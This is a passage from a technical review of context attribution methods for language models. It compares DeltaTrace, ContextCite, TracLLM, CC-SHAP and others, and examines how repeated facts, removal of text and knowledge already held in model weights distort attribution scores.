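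DeltaTrace's backward pass resembles the one that computes gradients in training, but a gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose restoring the context moves an internal value from −4 to 4, and an S-shaped (logistic) function turns this into a rise in output from 0.02 to 0.98. The curve is nearly flat at 4, so the slope there predicts a change of only 0.14. DeltaTrace instead uses the slope of the straight line between the two points, which gives the correct change of 0.96. When two multiplied quantities both change, it splits their joint effect equally, as a Shapley value would for two players. It applies this rule to one operation at a time inside the model, so a token's final score isn't generally its Shapley value.

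Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace. With Qwen3 8B, DeltaTrace had a better (lower) RISE score than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks, including mathematics (0.232 against 0.349). On six tasks that involve finding facts in a long text, it recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text. RISE is better suited to DeltaTrace than to FlashTrace because DeltaTrace divides up the effect of masking, but the recovery results don't depend on masking.

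In these RISE tests, DeltaTrace scored the reasoning and the answer together, so attribution couldn't shift from the prompt to the reasoning. If it scored only the final answer, the reasoning would be the same in both runs, and the measured difference could again be very small.

### What each method needs from the model

The methods also differ in how much access to the model they require:

| Method | Work for each new answer | Access required |
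|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 runs in the original tests | answer probabilities |
| AttriBoT | up to one run per source plus one, often on a small proxy | answer probabilities, from the model or the proxy |
| TracLLM | runs grow with $K \log n$ | answer probabilities, or only the text of new answers |
| AT2 | no ablations after training | attention weights, and answer probabilities for training |
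| TokenShapley | a nearest-neighbour search | hidden states |
| FlashTrace | about one run per hop | internal values |
| CAGE | one attribution for each generated sentence | depends on the method used to build the graph |
| DeltaTrace | two runs and one backward pass | weights and internal values |

TracLLM is the most direct option for a commercial model that returns only text. The model writes a new answer to each shortened context, and TracLLM compares it with the original answer using BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording, instead of measuring the original answer's probability. Wang and colleagues report that this also works well. It is less sensitive, though, because the wording may stay the same even when the answer's probability falls.

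AttriBoT's small proxy model needs only the text of the large model's answer, so an openly available model could also, in principle, compute the scores for an answer from a commercial one. However, Liu and colleagues tested only proxies from the same family as the large model, and scores from unrelated models may well correlate less closely with the large model's own.

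## How far do the scores depend on repetition in the context and on how text is removed?

Documents often state the same fact more than once, and a method that scores passages separately can then understate the fact's importance. Suppose two passages each state the answer to a question. The model gives the answer a probability of 0.2 without them, and 0.8 with either one or both. Deleting one passage leaves the probability at 0.8, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. Shapley scores average over both orders in which the passages can be added. The first passage added raises the probability by 0.6 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.3.

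With $n$ copies, each copy is added first in $1/n$ of the orders, so its Shapley value is $0.6/n$. Without the penalty, ContextCite's weights shrink faster as $n$ grows, because they count all subsets of the other sources equally and a copy has an effect only in the one subset in $2^{n-1}$ where the other $n-1$ copies are all absent.

| Copies | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each | Average over all subsets, each | Effect of deleting all copies |
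|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.6 |

ContextCite uses logits, which changes the numbers, but each additional copy still halves the weight of each copy. With ten copies, a random ablation has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of removing all of them. Even after 256 ablations, there is a 78% chance that none of them has lowered the answer's probability.

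None of the scores for single passages shows that the fact raised the probability by 0.6. An irrelevant passage would also get a leave-one-out score of 0, and ten unrelated clues that each raised the probability by 0.06 on their own would also get Shapley values of 0.06. Comparing the two scores helps, because the unrelated clues would have leave-one-out scores of 0.06 too. A Shapley value well above the leave-one-out score therefore suggests that other sources can replace this one. In the museum example, sentence A's Shapley value (0.45) was below its leave-one-out score (0.70) because each sentence raised the probability more when the other was present.

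The same problem arises when an experimenter wants to know what each of several cooperating language models contributed. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes giving every model an identical clone. Leave-one-out then fails because the clone still contributes what the removed model would have.

Repetition can also lower a CC-SHAP score. Suppose a fact contributes 0.6 of an answer's profile and one word in the question contributes the other 0.4. The same fact contributes 0.6 of the explanation's profile, but a different word contributes the other 0.4. If the fact counts as a single entry, CC-SHAP is 0.69. If ten copies of the fact share the 0.6 equally, CC-SHAP is 0.18, although the answer and the explanation depend on the fact as much as before. The score falls because ten products of 0.06 × 0.06 add up to a tenth of 0.6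 × 0.6. The score would also be low if the model took its answer from one copy and its explanation from another.

### Repeated facts in real documents

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the same fact appears in more than one place in long documents with charts and tables. One of its questions asks for the highest share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The dataset lists only the chart on page 7 as the source.

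In the main sample of 154 questions, 19.5% needed a fact that also appeared outside the listed source. In a larger pool that included the trial questions, this was true of 54% of the questions on financial reports. An AI model labelled the questions, and two human reviewers checked a sample of its labels. Correcting for the copies the model missed would raise the overall figure to 30–33%, but the correction is based on only 15 questions.

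Yuan and colleagues then covered the listed source with a grey box, or masked it in the text, and asked the question again. The table shows how many of the initially correct answers stayed correct.

| Model | Fact stated once, source masked | Fact repeated, listed source masked | Fact repeated, all copies masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16% | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3 8B | 20% | 77% | 31% |
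| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B (text only) | 11% | 76% | 20% |

For 41% to 56% of the repeated facts, masking the listed source left the answer correct, but masking every copy made it wrong. A test that removes only one passage would have missed the answer's dependence on the fact in these cases. The samples are small (25 to 32 repeated facts per model), and Yuan and colleagues chose prompts that always contained a copy, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Some answers stayed correct even with every copy masked because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

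They also ran ContextCite with the text-only model and 128 ablations. When a fact appeared once, its source ranked 2.7 on average. When the fact was repeated, the listed source ranked 13.0 on average and received about a third of the score. The copies together received about as much as a single source did without repetition. A low ContextCite score is therefore weak evidence that a passage's content didn't matter, unless someone has checked that the content appears nowhere else.

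Deleting all copies together solves this problem but requires finding them first. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact, search for passages that might repeat it and check each one. Masking the passages it found reduced the share of surviving answers for the three smaller models from 76–86% to 32–38%. This was 78% of the reduction from masking all known copies in the same way. Masking every passage that contained the same number or phrase worked slightly better, but it removed three times as much of the page. Only 27% of the additional passages it masked were real copies, since a figure like "41%" can appear in a report with several unrelated meanings.

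Deleting the passages separately and then together still doesn't show which copy the model used. If the answer stays the same when either passage is deleted but changes when both are, the model may have relied on one of them or combined the two.

Tests of attribution methods may also understate the problem of repetition. DocAttriBench, a set of questions for testing these methods, identifies the "correct" source by masking parts of a page and leaves out ambiguous cases. Yuan and colleagues estimate that it kept 68% of the questions without repeated facts but only 37% of the questions with repeated facts.

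### Scoring only what a passage adds

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite error, in which a method gives repeated text too much credit. If a prompt repeats an instruction five times, a reader who adds up the scores might think five independent sources influenced the model. The paper's method, RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), is unrelated to the RISE measure used to test FlashTrace.

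The method divides the prompt into blocks, such as instructions, retrieved passages and the question. A block's unique contribution is the information it provides about the output $\hat{T}$ to someone who already knows all the other blocks. In information theory, this is the conditional mutual information

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; \hat{T} \mid C_{\setminus i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\hat{T} \mid C_i, C_{\setminus i})}{p(\hat{T} \mid C_{\setminus i})}\right]$$

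where $C_i$ is the block, $C_{\setminus i}$ is the rest of the prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible prompts and outputs. The RISE score is $\Delta_i$ divided by the sum of these contributions for all blocks.

The logarithm inside the average is a leave-one-out score, because it compares the output's log-probability with and without the block. RISE therefore shares the weakness of leave-one-out scores. If two blocks are identical, neither adds information beyond the other, so both get zero. Sengupta and colleagues prove this, but elsewhere they suggest that one copy should keep the credit. In their example, two people tell a traveller to turn left. They want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none, but their formula treats the two alike.

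They also claim that adding a redundant block leaves the scores of the original blocks unchanged, but this is not true if the added block is an exact copy. If a prompt has one useful block, that block scores 1, but adding a copy of it makes both blocks score 0.

The experiments are small and don't clearly favour RISE. On 20 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, Sengupta and colleagues duplicated or reworded parts of the prompt without changing the model's answer. The table shows how similar the block rankings remained and how far the credit spread across copies.

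| Method | Similarity of rankings (higher is better) | Spread across copies (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Removing blocks | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Sengupta and colleagues write that RISE suppresses repetition better than the other methods, but attention weights suppressed it more in this test. RISE's spread is only 0.06 to 0.10 in another table. They attribute its unstable rankings to the way it moves credit away from copies.

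A second test, on 30 prompts with GPT-2, compared the effect of removing the two highest-scoring blocks with that of removing the two lowest-scoring ones. The difference in log-probability was 3.79 for both RISE and leave-one-out, with the same standard deviation, and −3.15 for attention weights. RISE and leave-one-out also had identical results on the other measure in this test, so they probably computed the same scores. The test is evidence that both methods beat attention weights, but it doesn't show that RISE improves on leave-one-out.

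RISE doesn't produce the scores for individual tokens that CC-SHAP needs. Mutual information is never negative, so RISE can't show that a block made the output less likely. Like CC-SHAP's ratios, RISE's scores don't show how large the total effect was.

### Missing information or broken text?

Most attribution methods measure how a model responds to a prompt with parts missing, but such a prompt may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. If the answer's probability falls, the cause may be the missing information or the unnatural form of the text that remains.

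In the museum example, an experimenter might want to know how much the word "half" matters in "Members pay half price on Thursdays". Deleting it leaves "Members pay price on Thursdays", which is ungrammatical. Replacing it with a mask token keeps the other words in position, but a model trained only to predict the next token may never have seen that token in ordinary text. Replacing it with "full" gives a normal sentence, but one that contradicts the original. The probability of "7 euros" may then fall because the new sentence supports 14 euros, not just because "half" is gone.

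CC-SHAP is more vulnerable to this problem than ContextCite, because it masks individual tokens while ContextCite deletes whole sentences. But deleting a sentence can also make the remaining text harder to understand. If one sentence introduces a museum and the next begins "It closes at nine", deleting the first leaves "it" without a referent. Part of the first sentence's score may come from making the second one understandable.

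Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used a second language model, the editor, to replace the removed words with fluent text. In their test, an attribution method ranks the words that led a model to classify a text, for example as a positive film review. The editor then rewrites the top 10% of the words to try to change the model's classification. If this fails, it rewrites the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. They consider an attribution method more faithful if the editor needs to change fewer words.

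To check whether the altered texts were still normal input for the model, they calculated how improbable 200 original sentences from film reviews were under the model. They counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if it was more improbable than 99% of the originals. They tested two versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, one that follows general instructions and one with extra training on the classification task. The ranges below cover three attribution methods and, in the last row, three editors.

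| How the words were altered | Out-of-distribution, general version | Out-of-distribution, version trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| Token for unknown words | 97–100% | 1–2% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Blocking the model's attention to the words | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Replacement by an editor | 1–11% | 0–2% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out that training on a narrow task makes a model less sensitive to unusual wording, so the low figures in the last column don't mean that the damaged sentences were normal. The figures for the general version are more relevant to CC-SHAP, since people mostly use general models to answer questions and explain the answers.

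With the general version, the three editors also gave largely the same results for which attribution methods were most faithful, while the other ways of altering the text often gave conflicting results. But the editors' shared results could still be wrong, because all three were trained on the same task. Their edits were also meant to change the classification, so the test measures how easily new words can reverse a decision as well as how much the old words mattered.

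Kernel SHAP, a regression method for approximating Shapley values, did little better than a random ranking. For the version trained on the task, the smallest editor had to rewrite an average of 44.1% of the words in the film-review sentences with Kernel SHAP, 44.6% with a random ranking and 33.5% with a simple gradient method. This doesn't show that Shapley values are useless, because Kernel SHAP also computes its scores from damaged inputs and may have approximated the values poorly. But it is a reason not to assume that CC-SHAP's token scores are accurate just because Shapley values satisfy attractive axioms.

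Replacing missing words with plausible text comes close to Lundberg and Lee's original definition, in which missing features vary as they would in the data. Martin and Haufe (2026) argue that Shapley values computed this way can reflect misleading associations in the data. Their method, *cc-Shapley* (short for "causal context Shapley"), uses causal knowledge to correct them. Despite the similar name, cc-Shapley is not a version of CC-SHAP and doesn't compare answers with explanations.

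### Comparing explanations with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, deal with damaged text by comparing each explanation with random choices of words. ICE stands for Intervention-Consistent Explanation. It keeps the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, removes the rest and measures how much of the prediction survives:

$$\frac{\text{score with the kept tokens} - \text{score with no text}}{\text{score with the full text} - \text{score with no text}}$$

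In ICE's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. The full text therefore raises the score by 0.28 and the two words raise it by 0.22, so they preserve 79% of the prediction. ICE repeats the measurement with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats, so chance would give 50%. Keeping only a random set damages the text just as much, so the effect of the damage should largely cancel out.

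Basu and Chakraborty remove tokens in two ways, by deleting them and by replacing them with pieces of other texts from the same dataset. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, with 500 examples per task. These are some of the win rates for attention weights:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
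| Llama 3.2 3B, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The same attribution method on the same model can therefore look much better than chance with one kind of removal and slightly worse than chance with the other. Such large gaps are unusual, though, and the median gap on the three tasks with short texts was 1.7 percentage points. Replacement isn't neutral either, because the borrowed text can contain evidence for or against the prediction. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap as uncertainty about the method's faithfulness.

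An earlier paper, *SyntaxShap* (2024), reports minimal differences between removing text by changing the model's attention and by replacing tokens with random ones from the model's vocabulary. It used sentences of only 5 to 15 tokens, and both techniques produce unnatural inputs, so their agreement doesn't show that either gives the right answer.

Replacing text with mask tokens caused the most problems. With GPT-2 and short film reviews, attention weights had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion but only about 13% with either of two kinds of mask token. Basu and Chakraborty therefore didn't use mask tokens in their main tests of language models.

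They also emphasise that, with deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had a win rate below 50%. They call these explanations "anti-faithful", meaning worse than random. But only two of the 18 were below 40%, so most were close to chance.

ICE tested neither CC-SHAP nor ContextCite. It did test LIME, which works much like ContextCite, but Basu and Chakraborty tried it only on BERT, an older model that classifies text. On short film reviews, LIME preserved more of the prediction than the other three methods, so it would have looked like the best method without a random baseline. But it was significantly better than random words in only 11.4% of the examples.

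CC-SHAP has no such baseline, and damaged text could raise its scores. Suppose an answer depends on one token and its explanation on another, so CC-SHAP should be 0. Suppose also that masking either of two other tokens damages the sentence enough to make any sensible continuation less likely. The profiles might then be (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which gives a CC-SHAP score of 0.53 entirely because of the damage. Computing CC-SHAP once with masking and once with replacement text would show how much the score depends on the kind of removal. Comparing the answer's profile with that of an explanation for an unrelated question about the same text would provide a baseline.

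### Metrics that reward keeping more words

The amount of text removed can also distort a comparison between attribution methods. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in two existing metrics, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. These require each token to have a score between 0 and 1, which they use as a probability. To compute Soft-NS, the experimenter keeps a token with a score of 0.7 in 70% of random trials and blanks out its internal representation in the rest. If $d$ is the resulting change in the model's predictions and $d_0$ is the change when every token is blank, then

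$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ d_0 - d)}{d_0}$$

A high value is supposed to mean that the method gave high scores to the tokens that matter. But a method can also do well by giving high scores to everything, because the model then sees more of the text. On long film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores beat every established method that Huang and Chan compared:

| Source of the scores | Words kept, on average | Soft-NS |
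|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Four gradient-based methods | 18–21 | 0.086–0.089 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text on average. For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.04 have an average of 0.34. Raising them to the power 0.5 gives 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5 and keep the same order. They repeat the comparison for shares from 5% to 95%.

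After the correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS with both models tested. But on short film reviews, random scores came first or second on the corrected version of Soft-NC, which removes the high-scoring tokens instead of keeping them. Most methods beat random scores on Soft-NS only when the model received at least half of the text. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the inputs still contain blanked-out tokens and don't correspond to any natural text.

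CC-SHAP rescales both profiles, so the size of a method's scores doesn't affect it in this way. ContextCite sets most of its weights to zero, so it would keep few words under the uncorrected Soft-NS and could do worse than random scores for that reason alone.

Its usual test, the top-$k$ log-probability drop, has a similar weakness when sentences differ in length. Deleting the five highest-scoring sentences removes more text if a method tends to choose long ones, so the drop may be larger even if the method is no better at finding the text the answer depends on. A fairer comparison would delete about the same number of words for each method and report the drop from deleting that many words at random.

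## What do the scores show when the model already knows the answer?

A fact stated in the prompt can also be stored in the model's weights. Deleting every passage that states the fact doesn't remove it from the weights, so no ablation of the prompt can show how much the answer depends on the fact itself.

Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.88 when the prompt contains only the question, and 0.90 when it also contains ten passages. The total context effect is 0.02, so the Shapley values of the ten passages add up to 0.02. If one passage states the answer word for word and the other nine have no effect, that passage scores 0.02. For a model that has never learned the fact, the same passage might raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.90 and score 0.80.

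A near-zero score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows its content. Running the model on the question alone helps to tell these apart. If the answer has a low probability without the context, prior knowledge can't explain a passage's low score, though repetition elsewhere in the context can. If the probability is high, the score is almost no evidence about the passage's relevance. Even then, the model may not know the passage's content, since it can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question.

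### The same passages before and after fine-tuning

Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on models whose knowledge they had changed. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They could then score the same passages with the base and fine-tuned versions of each model.

Their test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages come from the fine-tuning documents ("seen") and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning ("unseen"). For each kind, a search program found ten candidates and GPT-4o picked the best three. GPT-4o then joined all six into one continuous text, with markers where each passage began.

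Fine-tuning changed what the models knew. Without any context, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B. Gains this large would be surprising if the models had only read related documents. At one point, Trinh and colleagues say the questions and correct answers were drawn from the fine-tuning data. If the models did train on them, they may have memorised the answers without learning much from the passages marked as seen.

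### Four measures

The base-model context attribution score (BCS) tests whether a method finds the passages that the base model needs. It uses the share of correct answers instead of the probability of one answer. Suppose the base model gets 40% of the questions right without context and 60% with all six passages, a gain of 20 points. With only the passage that the method ranks first, it gets 50% right, so that passage recovers half of the gain. With that passage removed and the other five present, it gets 45% right, so the removal costs three quarters of the gain. BCS is the geometric mean of the two shares:

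$$\text{BCS} = \sqrt{0.50 \times 0.75} = 0.61$$

The same calculation works for the top two or three passages.

Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) measures how similarly a method ranks the six passages for the base model and the fine-tuned model. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage which supports the answer still does so after the model has learned its content, so its rank should not change. They compare the rankings by rank-biased overlap:

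$$\text{RBO} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d=1}^{6} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d$$

Here $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ passages that the two rankings have in common. With the chosen setting of $\rho = 0.5$, agreement on the first passage counts for half of the score, agreement on the top two for a quarter, and so on.

A method could rank the passages consistently but wrongly, so the attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of the two measures, which is high only when both are high.

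Source separation precision (SSP) is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as seen or unseen. Guessing would score 0.5. Trinh and colleagues compute SSP only for questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the base model, answers correctly without context.

### Unstable rankings

These are the CAC scores, with the BCS scores for the top-ranked passage:

| Method | CAC, Llama 3 8B | CAC, Qwen3 8B | CAC, Qwen3 32B | BCS, Llama 3 8B | BCS, Qwen3 8B | BCS, Qwen3 32B |
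|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

TracLLM was best at finding useful passages, with the highest BCS in seven of the nine combinations of model and number of top passages, but its rankings were among the least stable. No method had an APS above 0.48. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on what the model knows as well as on the context.

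In two random rankings of six passages, the top $d$ have on average $d/6$ of their members in common, which gives a CAC score of 0.31, or 0.33 with a version of the measure that extrapolates beyond sixth place. TracLLM's rankings after fine-tuning agreed with its earlier ones hardly more than random rankings would, and the same is true of AttriBoT with the two smaller models. ContextCite's score of 0.56 with the largest model is clearly better than chance.

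This baseline assumes that each method ranks the six passages, which is how the study defines its measures. TokenShapley scores tokens, but Trinh and colleagues sum the scores within each passage. If the methods had ranked single sentences, chance agreement would be much lower.

Near-chance agreement is still hard to interpret, because RBO depends heavily on which passage ranks first. If two rankings differ only in the order of the top two passages, RBO falls to 0.48. Two passages with almost equal scores can swap places for trivial reasons, and ContextCite often gives several passages a score of exactly zero, so their order depends on how the software handles ties.

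Fine-tuning also changes more than the knowledge in question. It may change the answer the model gives with the context, in which case the two rankings explain different answers. Trinh and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the same base model on unrelated documents and comparing the rankings again, which would be a useful control. If the rankings changed just as much, knowledge overlap would not be the cause.

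More direct evidence of overlap comes from fine-tuning. Afterwards, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted towards lower values, as they should if the context matters less to a model that already knows the material. TokenShapley's scores, which don't depend on the answer's probability, hardly changed.

The BCS values for Llama 3 8B may depend on very few questions. All 18 of the shares used to calculate these values for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding. This would happen if the full context had increased the number of correct answers by only eight, in which case one question would change a share by 0.125. The shares for Qwen3 8B are consistent with a gain of 43 questions. TracLLM's lead is large and appears with all three models, so it is probably real, but smaller differences between methods may not be.

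### Would the usual tests reveal the problem?

Trinh and colleagues argue that the top-$k$ log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score can't reveal the effect of overlap, because both measure how the answer's probability responds to deletions. If a supporting passage gets a low score because the model already knows its content, deleting the passage also barely changes the answer's probability, so the low score counts as accurate.

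On three other datasets, these tests ranked the methods differently from APS. With Llama 3 8B on TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, ContextCite had a linear datamodeling score of 0.97 and TracLLM had 0.64. But Trinh and colleagues computed APS only on the cybersecurity questions, so the difference in rankings could just as easily come from the datasets as from the measures.

One result on TyDi QA is also odd. Deleting ContextCite's top source lowered the answer's log-probability by 64.2, while deleting AttriBoT's top source lowered it by 38.9. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores, and no method can beat exact leave-one-out scores on this test because they measure the same drop. Either AttriBoT's approximation was poor here or the two methods scored different units of text.

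### Telling seen passages from unseen ones

Every SSP result was close to 0.5. The best, 0.52, came from TokenShapley with Llama 3 8B. Trinh and colleagues conclude that attribution scores can't separate knowledge in the context from knowledge in the weights.

None of the four methods was designed to make this distinction, so Trinh and colleagues had to add rules for turning scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as unseen if it has at least a sixth of the total positive score. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they first divide all positive scores by the largest one. A passage with a rescaled score of $s$ then counts as unseen if

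$$s \ge p\,(1-s)$$

where $p$ is how well the model can produce the response without context. If $p$ is 1, the threshold is 0.5. Under either rule, the top passage counts as unseen whenever its score is positive, even if it raised the answer's probability by only 0.001. The choice of threshold probably isn't to blame for the poor results, though, because with the two smaller models the scores did no better than chance at any threshold.

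The choice of questions is a more serious problem, because SSP covers only questions that the fine-tuned model can answer without context. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.97 with the question alone, a passage that states the answer can add at most 0.03, whether or not the model saw it in training, so seen and unseen passages will both get scores near zero. Even a perfectly accurate measure of what each passage changed would fail to separate them, because a passage can be new to the model when the answer it supports is not. The result shows that nobody should use these scores to infer whether a model has seen a passage in training, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong about how the passages affected the answer.

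Fine-tuning may also be a poor substitute for pre-training, the much longer first stage in which a model learns most of its facts. A fact that appeared in thousands of documents may affect a model's answers differently from one it learned from a small collection. Trinh and colleagues chose fine-tuning because companies rarely disclose what data they pre-trained their models on, and they suggest repeating the study with other fine-tuning methods.

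Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, studied knowledge from pre-training. They treated Wikipedia passages from early 2017 or before as part of the models' pre-training data, and passages from after 1 February 2018 as unseen. Measures of how probable a passage was barely distinguished the two groups. The models' internal states did distinguish them, but not well enough to establish the source of a single answer.

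### Is a near-zero score a mistake?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that if a model uses what it learned in pre-training and not the context, context attribution should attribute the statement to no part of the context. They would therefore not call a low score for a supporting passage an error in this case. They list such scores among ContextCite's limitations, but only as behaviour that users may find unintuitive.

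Trinh and colleagues want a passage to score highly if it contributes to a correct answer, whether the model takes the knowledge from the passage or from its weights. Their example is a question about pandas, a software library for data analysis. The passage correctly states that the function *df.append()* works in version 1.x, a fact already stored in the model's weights. A programmer would need the passage to check the answer, but it may score as low as an irrelevant one.

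Deleting the pandas passage has almost no effect on the answer, so a near-zero score is correct as a measure of how much the passage affected the answer, but it would be misleading as a measure of whether the passage supports it.

Trinh and colleagues' position is somewhat inconsistent, because they also adopt the contributive definition of attribution, which concerns what caused the answer. They call a passage necessary if removing it makes the answer wrong. By that standard, a passage the base model needed may no longer be necessary after fine-tuning, in which case its score should change. They also describe an attribution score as a property of the context and the model together. An unstable ranking is therefore a fault only if the scores are meant to measure support.

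There is a way to give "the contribution of the knowledge" a causal meaning, but it requires removing the knowledge from the weights as well as from the prompt. Suppose two versions of a model differ only in whether they have learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The probabilities of "Berlin" might be:

| | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Version that has not learned the fact | 0.05 | 0.98 |
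| Version that has learned it | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In the version that has learned the fact, the document adds 0.02. We can also compute Shapley values with the document and the learned fact as the two players. The document adds 0.93 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.475. The learned fact gets 0.465, so the two split the credit almost equally, just as two copies of a fact in the prompt would.

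Comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one gives all four numbers in such a table. Outside an experiment, though, nobody has a second version of the model that lacks only the fact in question. A smaller model with less knowledge could serve as a rough substitute, but the result would partly reflect other differences between the models. If the goal is only to check whether a passage supports the answer, it is simpler to have a person or another model compare the two texts directly.

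### Tools that discard evidence or reward citations

Some tools use attribution scores to shorten the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer questions from two datasets, kept only the sentences that ContextCite scored highest, and asked the same questions again. The answers improved on both datasets, probably because the context contained less irrelevant text.

If a passage scores low because the model already knows its content, pruning it usually won't harm that model's answers, but the reader still needs it. In the pandas case, the tool could discard the only passage that shows which version the answer applies to. The shortened context could also be inadequate for a model that doesn't know the fact. If all the scores are tiny, small disturbances may determine which passages are kept.

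Cohen-Wang and colleagues also checked answers by showing the model only the top-scoring sentences and asking whether the answer followed from them. This identified wrong answers better than showing the model the whole context. When the model already knows what the context says, a correct answer could fail this check because the sentence that supports it isn't among the top-scoring ones.

Trinh and colleagues single out SelfCite as a system that treats attribution scores as evidence, although they didn't test it. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used ablation to improve the citations that a model attaches to its statements. For a statement $r$ and a set of cited sentences $E$ from the context $C$, the reward is

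$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

with the question and the earlier part of the response left in the prompt. The first term is high if the cited sentences alone are enough for the model to produce the statement. The second is low if the model can't produce it without them.

Suppose the context has one passage that supports a statement and one irrelevant passage. The model assigns the statement a probability of 0.90 whenever the supporting passage is present. Without that passage, the probability is 0.10 if the fact is new to the model and 0.88 if the model already knows it.

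| Cited passage | Reward if the fact is new | Reward if the model knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| Irrelevant | −2.20 | −0.02 |

The correct citation still gets the higher reward, but the gap is about a hundred times smaller. If deleting a passage changed one of the probabilities by 5% for some unrelated reason, the irrelevant citation could get the higher reward instead.

SelfCite can work with small rewards because it uses them only to rank citations. The model proposes ten citations for each statement, about five of them distinct on average, and SelfCite keeps the one with the highest reward. It can also use the citations it keeps to train the model. In the example, citing nothing would have a reward of −0.02, so SelfCite would still rank the supporting passage higher, even though the model barely needed it. This suits readers who want evidence, but a strictly contributive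 method wouldn't do it.

Chuang and colleagues say that citations should point to the text the model actually used, but in their benchmark GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support the statement. SelfCite raised the average score, which combines precision and recall, from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. It also helped on HotpotQA (64.1 to 71.1), whose questions are about Wikipedia articles that the model may well have seen in training. So overlap between the context and what the model already knows evidently doesn't make the reward useless, probably partly because the citations the model proposes are mostly sensible and even a poor choice among them is rarely absurd. Comparing the gains for statements that the model can and can't produce without the context would show how much overlap reduces them.

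### What overlap does to CC-SHAP

When a model answers from memory, CC-SHAP attributes most of the answer to the question. With the document and the question each treated as one player, the document's share was 52% for the museum leaflet but only 6% in the Berlin case. Suppose the model explains each answer by referring to the text it was given, and 30% of the explanation's profile comes from the question and 70% from the document.

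| | Share of the question | Share of the document | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.30 | 0.70 | |
| "Nine", which the model learned from the leaflet | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| "Berlin", which it already knew | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

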